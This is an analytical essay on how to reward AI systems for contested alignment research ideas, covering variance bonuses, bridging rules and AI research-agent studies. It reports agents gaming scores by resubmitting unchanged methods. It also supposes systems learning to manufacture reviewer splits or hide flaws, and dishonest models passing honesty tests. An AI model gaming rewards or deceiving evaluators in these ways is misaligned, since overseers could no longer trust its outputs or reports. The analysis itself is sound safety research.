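Suppose half the reviewers give a proposal 9 on a 1-to-9 scale and the other half give it 1. The average is 5 and every score is 4 points from it, so the standard deviation is 4 and the variance is 16. With a bonus of c for each point of standard deviation, this proposal beats one that everyone rates 7 if 5 + 4c > 7, or c > 0.5. With a bonus of v for each unit of variance, it wins if 5 + 16v > 7, or v > 0.125.

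The figure of 0.125 is also the point at which a split can beat perfection. If a share p of the reviewers give a 1 and the rest give a 9, the total is

9 − 8p + 64vp(1 − p).

This total exceeds 9 only if v > 1/(8(1 − p)), which is impossible when v is 0.125 or less. But at v = 0.35, roughly the right bonus if payoffs double with each point and all disagreement is principled, the highest possible total is about 11.3. A proposal reaches that total when about a third of the reviewers give it the lowest score and the rest give it the highest, so a system trained on this reward would do better with such a proposal than with one that every reviewer gave the highest score.

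A bonus on the standard deviation is riskier for excellent work. If one reviewer in ten gives a proposal a 1 and the rest give it 9s, it beats a proposal with unanimous 9s once the bonus exceeds a third of a point per point of standard deviation.

A smaller bonus still rewards extra spread. With v = 0.1, the even split of 9s and 1s totals only 6.6. But suppose an author has a sound result that every reviewer would rate 7, and adds a claim that it overturns the field. Half the reviewers now rate it 9 and the other half rate it 4. The average falls to 6.5, but the variance is 6.25, so the total rises from 7 to 7.125. In the training formula from the previous section, at b = 0.2, that 0.125 advantage would nearly double the odds of the exaggerated version over the plain one.

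### Ways to split reviewers without a better idea

Applicants can create disagreement among reviewers by adding an extreme claim or by being vague. Vagueness can divide reviewers because it lets them imagine different projects. If a proposal promises to "measure what a language model wants", one reviewer may imagine a lie detector and give it a 9, while another notices that it never defines wanting and gives it a 2.

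An author can also take a side in an existing dispute, such as the one about tumors in Linton's example, without adding anything to the argument. They can go further and flatter one school by using its vocabulary, citing its leaders and dismissing its rivals.

Less obviously, rewarding disagreement can also favor work that few people can check. A proposal that depends on a forty-page proof may get high scores from reviewers who trust the proof and low scores from those who don't, even though nobody has found out whether it is right.

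Some good research also does these things. A scientist may have to take sides to test a theory, and some important proofs are long. So a developer can't just ban these methods, and a reward based only on scores can't distinguish an honest use from a cynical one. Yang and Zhang's results for moderately novel papers suggest that promotional wording may also help divide reviewers.

### Curious agents and the noisy TV

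The closest experiments involve AI agents that explore games and mazes. Developers sometimes reward such an agent for curiosity, measured by how badly it predicts what it will see next. The reward draws the agent to unfamiliar places and fades as the agent learns to predict them. But the reward never fades while the agent watches a television showing random pictures, because those stay unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

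*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and let the agents change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not noticed this problem in ordinary video games, so it depends on the environment having an easy source of noise, such as the television.

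Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, tried a reward much more like a variance bonus. They trained five models to predict what an agent would see and rewarded the agent for going where the predictions varied most. If the pictures are random, all five models eventually predict the average picture, so the disagreement fades and the agent should stop seeking them out.

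In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several rewards in a simple driving task. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that replaced what it saw with random numbers. The table shows how much of the environment the agents explored.

| What earned the reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error (one common version) | 91% | 13% |
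| Improvement in prediction | 77% | 67% |

Rewarding disagreement was far safer than rewarding prediction error, but the agents still lost a third of their coverage. Rewarding improvement, which is Hou and colleagues' own method, did better than rewarding disagreement in the noisy version, but the difference could be chance because they ran each method only five times and the results varied widely. Rewarding improvement also did better than rewarding raw prediction error in a simulation in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), where agents explored a grid in which some cells were predictable and others showed random patterns. Agents rewarded for prediction error finished with an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.9 for agents rewarded for improvement.

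The comparison with research ideas is imperfect. An agent can get random pictures without effort, but a system that wrote gibberish would get low scores from everyone and earn no bonus. To earn one, it would have to find text that some experts admire, which is harder.

In another respect, rewarding disagreement is more of a problem for research ideas. The predictions of Pathak and colleagues' models converge because the models are trained on what happens next. Experts rating untested ideas don't find out whether their ratings were right, so a reliable source of disagreement could keep earning rewards indefinitely.

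People may share this attraction. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 people search for cash prizes in a maze of images, most of which appeared at random. Those who had found the smallest prize kept exploring the random part over four more rounds, with no sign of losing interest, even though participants had generally learned the route to the prize.

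### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and shares. An angry reply counts as engagement, much as a hostile reviewer's score adds to a variance bonus.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Users valued the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but valued its political posts less (by 0.18). So the algorithm's reward favored divisive posts that users did not especially want.

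More recent experiments suggest that the choice of ranking rule affects users' political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not significantly change hostility between the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 users and reports that ranking can reduce polarization without reducing engagement.

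These studies support only part of the worry about research. Rewarding engagement differs from rewarding disagreement, since a post that everyone loves also gets shared. The audit by Milli and colleagues measured which existing posts an algorithm selects, but not whether users respond by writing angrier ones. They suspect that users do, which would make the long-term effect larger than the one they measured. Training an AI system both selects among its outputs and changes what it writes next.

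### How applicants and reviewers might adapt

Under a champion rule, an applicant needs to convince only one person, so the sensible strategy is to guess who that will be and write for them, even if that annoys everyone else. Funders can make this harder by drawing reviewers at random from a large pool and keeping their names secret, but applicants soon learn a program manager's tastes.

Reviewers also have more reason to exaggerate when extreme scores count for more. Changing a 7 to a 9 raises the average of five scores by 0.4 points, but it can raise the highest score by 2. If the highest score decides, a submission whose supporter honestly gives it an 8 loses to one whose supporter gives every favorite a 9.

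A variance bonus gives reviewers a reason to submit scores that don't reflect their opinions. As shown earlier, a very low score can raise a proposal's total, so a friend of the applicant could help by pretending to hate the proposal. A hostile reviewer who understood the rule would avoid the lowest scores. If v = 0.35 and the other four reviewers give an 8, the most damaging whole-number score is a 6, which lowers the total from 8 to 7.8.

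Nobody seems to have directly studied whether applicants or grant reviewers do any of this. The best evidence that raters adapt to a scoring rule comes from Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In February 2022, it stopped deciding by majority and began to favor notes that appealed to people who usually disagreed with each other. It announced the change to raters in a banner.

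*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared ratings before and after the new rule. A measure of how neatly raters split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and it also fell among people who took part in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest this is partly because new members earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than verifying its sources. Because the rule wasn't randomly assigned, other changes on the platform could explain some of these results.

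### Which safeguards would work?

A cap on the bonus limits how much a manufactured split can raise a proposal's score. If the bonus can't exceed half a point, a proposal rated evenly between 9s and 1s scores at most 5.5 and ranks below an ordinary proposal that everyone rates at 6. This may be enough for a funder. In training at b = 0.2, though, a half-point bonus still raises a contested idea's frequency about 12-fold relative to an undisputed idea with the same average, so a developer would need a much lower cap or a stronger restraint.

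Requiring a high score with written reasons prevents authors from earning a bonus for work that nobody admires. The reasons matter more than the score, since the even split already contains many 9s. A reviewer who champions a proposal should have to explain what it could achieve and answer the critics' main objection. The bonus should also depend on scores above a fixed level, such as 7, instead of distance from the average. A fake 1 then never helps a proposal, although exaggerating an 8 still does.

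**Asking new raters** removes most accidental splits. In the earlier example, one proposal in ten had a variance above 4.6 among three reviewers by luck, but only one in a hundred would do so in two separate groups. A second group does little against deliberate controversy, because a partisan or vague proposal will divide it too. A developer could check for vagueness by asking each rater to state the proposal's main claim. If supporters and critics describe different claims, the author should clarify the proposal and the raters should score it again.

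**A floor for soundness** excludes proposals with serious defects before anyone calculates a bonus. Gu and colleagues use something similar in their system for learning one researcher's taste. An AI judge deducts points if an idea misrepresents earlier work, presents hoped-for results as established, repeats existing research, would matter little even if it succeeded, or has a plan that doesn't fit its question. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the reward. This should also make promotional language less likely to split raters, but it can't remove a partisan premise. Because the judge stays fixed during training, the system may learn to produce ideas whose flaws the judge misses.

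The minimum standard also has to be narrow. If reviewers must judge whether an idea is likely to be true, the rater penalty returns, and Capecchi's third project would have failed the standard. It is safer to have them check whether the citations are accurate, whether someone could carry out the plan and whether the result could prove the author wrong.

**Checking later results** is the only one of these safeguards that tests whether the disputed ideas were any good. It also provides the correction that Pathak and colleagues' agents get automatically. A developer could run the comparison of contested and uncontested projects described earlier, and drop the bonus if the contested ones did no better. Even the smaller version, with about 200 projects in each group, would take 40,000 hours of work at the 100 hours per project that Si and colleagues' researchers spent. The curiosity experiments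 also suggest rewarding ideas that settle a disagreement instead of ideas that cause one.

### Rewarding agreement across divides

Community Notes uses the opposite design, which researchers call bridging. It rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives its model, which in words is

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

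The model estimates these positions from past ratings, and they often reflect politics. The last term accounts for support that comes from sharing a side, and whether the public sees the note depends only on the helpfulness term.

For example, suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 with an overall average of 0.5, and 80 raters have position +1 while 20 have position −1. All are equally generous. A partisan note gets a 1 from each of the 80 and a 0 from each of the 20, so its average is 0.8. Another note gets 0.7 from everyone. The partisan note has the higher average, but the model gives it a position of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. The other note gets a position of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.2, so it ranks higher. In this simple case, the model gives both camps equal weight regardless of their size.

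A stricter version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each item by its support in the group that likes it least. The next table applies these rules to research ideas, with supporters and critics as the two groups and average scores instead of rates of agreement.

| Experts' scores | Average | Average plus 0.2 per unit of variance | Equal weight for each camp | Least favorable camp |
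|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives a 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 40% give a 9 and 60% give a 2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 10% give a 9 and 90% give a 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2 |

Bridging removes most of the benefit of flattering one camp, but it also favors the idea that nobody objects to. Giving the camps equal weight raises the scores of ideas with few supporters, and it helps the idea that only a tenth of experts like more than the variance bonus does. But neither contested idea can win while its critics still give it a 2, and under the strictest rule an unorthodox idea needs the approval of the experts who think it is wrong.

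Community Notes shows how hard such a standard can be to meet. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never got enough agreement to be shown to the public. Those notes made factual claims that people could check, so winning over opponents of an untested research idea would probably be harder.

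Bridging is better suited to judging whether a test is fair than whether an idea is right. Researchers who think a theory is false can still agree that a proposed experiment would show that it is. Their approval is strong evidence that the author has not relied on vagueness or flattery. A funder could require this agreement for the soundness check and leave the ranking to the idea's supporters.

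## How could AI systems be rewarded for heterodox alignment ideas?

Developers could let a minority of experts choose which alignment ideas to test, and reward an AI system for producing similar ideas only after seeing the results. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with others on alignment research, so the argument for it relies on arithmetic and related experiments. The argument is strongest for ideas that a small experiment can check, but many alignment ideas can't be checked that way.

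### Why alignment ideas are hard to judge

In most AI research, a developer can train a model, measure how well it performs and try again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this works less well for alignment. Researchers need to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They instead use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings, and must judge how much the results reveal about the system they are worried about.

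Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable model, reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding which research directions deserve more money is also fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to take over more of this work, which would leave people to evaluate the results, much as a funding body evaluates the results of its grants.

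Experts also disagree about the problem itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Two careful experts from different groups could disagree about a proposal because only one of them believes in the danger it addresses. But some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

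### How far experts' ratings differ

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas by multiplying each area's two average ratings, which is close to a mean-score rule.

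They published averages and variances but not individual ratings. However, each area had so few raters that, in the cases below, only one or two sets of importance ratings fit the published figures.

| Research area | Mean importance | Variance | Ratings that fit these figures | Median | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities in AI models | 4.38 | 0.38 | Seven 5s, eight 4s and one 3 | 4 | 6th |
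| Building AI architectures that people can verify | 3.92 | 2.63 | Seven or eight 5s, up to two 4s, and three or four 1s and 2s | 5 | 45th |
| Working out what parts of a neural network do | 3.43 | 2.95 | Four or five 4s and 5s, and two or three 1s and 2s | 4 | 60th |

Most people who rated verifiable architectures gave them the highest possible score for importance. Their median importance score is higher than that of hidden capabilities, but their mean is lower. This looks like a penalty from averaging, though low tractability ratings also hurt the area's overall rank.

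The scale's upper limit explains little of the difference in spread. The ratings for verifiable architectures have about 76% of the maximum variance possible given their average, compared with 17% for hidden capabilities.

The survey can't show whether these splits are principled. About nine in ten invitees did not complete it, and the most disputed of 76 small groups will look more divided than it really is. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the questions also put long-term research at a disadvantage by setting a budget of $10 million and a limit of two years. The five areas with the most agreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection, while theoretical areas came near the bottom. An AI system trained on these averages would probably learn to propose more evaluations.

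*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test uses only judgments they felt strongly about. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. The AI model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing, so replacing human experts with AI raters would be premature.

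The discussion and the filter suit a test that needs reliable answers. But they probably remove many of the proposals that experts still disagree about, so a system trained on the resulting data would learn little about contested ideas.

### How AI-produced research fared in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to each reduce one of ten known faults in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score based on several benchmarks. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each.

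The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. This comparison favors the agents, because they learned from earlier scores while the researchers had only one attempt, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results. But their methods also worked on a hidden benchmark and on larger models, so the agents did more than exploit the tests. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because the work came out of its fellowship program and used its model, Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues originally called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later, narrower title describes it better.

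The agents succeeded with conventional methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from the existing literature. For deception, the best AI idea and the best human idea both trained the model to give the honest answer it would have given without pressure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a harder kind of task. For each of two unpublished papers, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the paper's central question. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, is close to alignment. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

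The agents did all the engineering and started with hypotheses much like the human authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the human experts later noticed, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers coauthored the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced similar failures, but newer models may do better.

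The contrast between the studies suggests that agents do much better when they can measure their own progress. Most alignment proposals have both measurable and unmeasurable parts. For example, a developer can measure whether a training method raises a small model's honesty score, but it is still a matter of opinion whether that score would mean anything for a system clever enough to recognize the test.

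### Six designs and one contested proposal

Suppose an AI system writes two proposals for making language models more honest, and six experts rate each from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. The routine proposal is to train on more examples of honest answers, and every expert gives it a 6. The contested proposal is to first train the model to lie on request, on the theory that learning to recognize its own lies will make it easier for the model to stop lying. Two experts think this could work and give it a 9. The other four expect it to make the model better at lying and give it a 3, so the proposal averages 5.

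The table compares six ways to treat the contested proposal. The first three are rules for training the system that writes the proposals. They assume the system produced the two kinds of proposal equally often before this training and that b, the restraint in the training formula described earlier, is 0.2.

| Design | What happens to the contested proposal | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
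| Train on the mean | It falls from half of the output to 0.7% | Ratings only |
| Train on the mean but keep a varied set | It keeps the share reserved for ideas of its kind, such as 10% | A way to sort ideas, and output spent on kinds with low ratings |
| Train a separate reward model for each view | It makes up about a third of the combined output | Many ratings from experts on each side |
| Let one expert's reasoned support buy a cheap test | It gets a test | One experiment and the expert's time |
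| Draw contested ideas at random for testing | It has a 10% chance of a test if the budget covers 5 of 50 | Five experiments |
| Reward later results | It earns a reward only if the experiment succeeds | An experiment for every idea used in training |

Training on the mean gives the right result if the four critics are right. If they share a mistake, the system almost stops producing ideas like this one, and the developer loses the chance to discover the mistake.

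Keeping a varied set of ideas protects the proposal only if the developer recognizes the proposal as a separate kind. Otherwise, the system could fill its quota with versions of the same method. A list of known approaches would also miss ideas that nobody has yet developed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, tries to include early work but by its own account mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

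Variety may not improve results either. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they scored. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those found without the judge. In a broader test of the trained models' behavior, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

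Training a separate reward model for each camp of experts could work if experts belong to stable camps, as the survey of 111 experts suggests. But each model would need many ratings from its camp, and the average respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey assessed only about five research areas. None of the models would favor an idea that every camp dislikes.

Letting an expert who supports an idea have it tested makes use of what that expert knows. The expert should say in advance which result would count against the idea. For the contested proposal, the developer could train several small models with and without the lying stage, then compare their honesty on questions left out of both groups' training. This approach fails if experts use their tests on friends' ideas, or if the test is too weak to detect a real effect. Limiting the number of tests per expert, as golden tickets do, would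 help only with the first problem.

A random draw avoids favoritism but makes no use of what the supporters know. If only one contested idea in fifty is good, five tests have about a 10% chance of including a good one, so the developer would have to continue for years or run many more tests to learn how often contested ideas succeed.

Rewarding AI systems for results avoids relying on experts' opinions, but it works only when something measurable happens soon. Citations can be used for more kinds of research, and Tong and colleagues call them a community verdict, but for a heterodox idea that verdict may come from the same community that rejected it.

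Agents can also cheat on measured results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Testing ideas or training on them

Testing a bad idea uses up one experiment, but rewarding it changes what the system writes from then on. At b = 0.2, one undeserved point of reward makes every idea that receives it about 150 times more common relative to the alternatives. The developer may later correct the reward, but by then the system will rarely produce the ideas needed to show that the reward was wrong.

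If experts use their split ratings of the system's ideas only to choose the next experiment, and not as rewards in training, the system also has no incentive to seek controversy.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the difference. Its researchers built software that automatically carries out AI-written ideas for improving language models, and they used the results in two ways. The first was to guide a search for better ideas while leaving the idea-writing models unchanged. On a mathematics task, the best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method.

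In the second, they trained the model that wrote the ideas, using the results as the reward. Average accuracy on the same task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% (counting failed runs as zero), but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On another task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas before training and 119 of 128 afterwards. The researchers tried penalizing similar ideas but stopped when they saw no clear gain early on, so they did not fully test that remedy.

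The training reward was an average over attempts, which can work against risky ideas even when no experts are involved. For example, training favors a simple change that scores 50% every time over a complicated one that scores 70% when it works but crashes six times in ten, because the complicated one averages only 28%. But someone who tries both several times and keeps the best result will probably end up with the complicated one.

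The search used stronger models than the training did, so this is not a clean comparison of testing with training. The cause of the narrowing is also uncertain. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes two AI models that read the same evidence and recommended different next steps. One proposed changing the training objective to improve the best ideas, and the other proposed better software for carrying out complicated ideas, the direction the original researchers had chosen.

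Testing can also cause a good idea to be rejected, as may have happened when Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up their ambitious hypotheses after weak experiments. A developer should therefore record how large an effect each test could have detected, and not treat every failed test as a refutation.

### Shared mistakes and persuasive ones

Consensus ratings can reinforce errors that a whole field shares. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments and a better theory. In alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers a similar mistake.

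Shared assumptions can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies check whether an AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and each would miss such a system 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it because they rely on the same false assumption, the overall chance that all ten miss it is about 10%.

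An eleventh study based on the same assumption would barely change that figure, but one based on a different assumption would lower it to 6%, even if it missed such a system 60% of the time. Average ratings of individual proposals don't capture this benefit, because it depends on what the other studies assume.

Rewarding any proposal that persuades a minority of experts has the opposite danger of rewarding flawed proposals. Suppose a flawed proposal has a 10% chance of fooling each of the six experts independently. It will fool at least one of them 47% of the time, but four or more only about once in 800 cases. A system trained to win over a single expert would learn to write proposals with flaws that one expert is likely to miss.

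If all six experts overlook a flaw, neither a majority nor an average of their ratings will reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Acting on a contested idea

Deploying a wrong safety idea can do far more harm than exploring it. Suppose value doubles with each point on the scale, so the contested honesty proposal is worth 256 if its supporters are right. If its critics are right and a developer has already deployed it, the resulting dishonest system does 500 worth of damage. If the supporters have a one-in-three chance of being right, deploying the idea immediately has an expected value of −248. Testing it on a small model that nobody deploys risks little more than the resources spent on the experiment.

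The value of the test depends on how often a bad idea would pass it. Suppose the proposal has an 80% chance of passing if its supporters are right.

| Chance of passing if the critics are right | Chance that the supporters are right after a pass | Expected value of using the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | +105 |
| 60% | 40% | −198 |

The second row is a serious possibility here, because a model that has become better at lying may also do well on an honesty test. The developer would then need evidence harder to fake, such as measurements of the model's internal workings that indicate whether it believes what it says.
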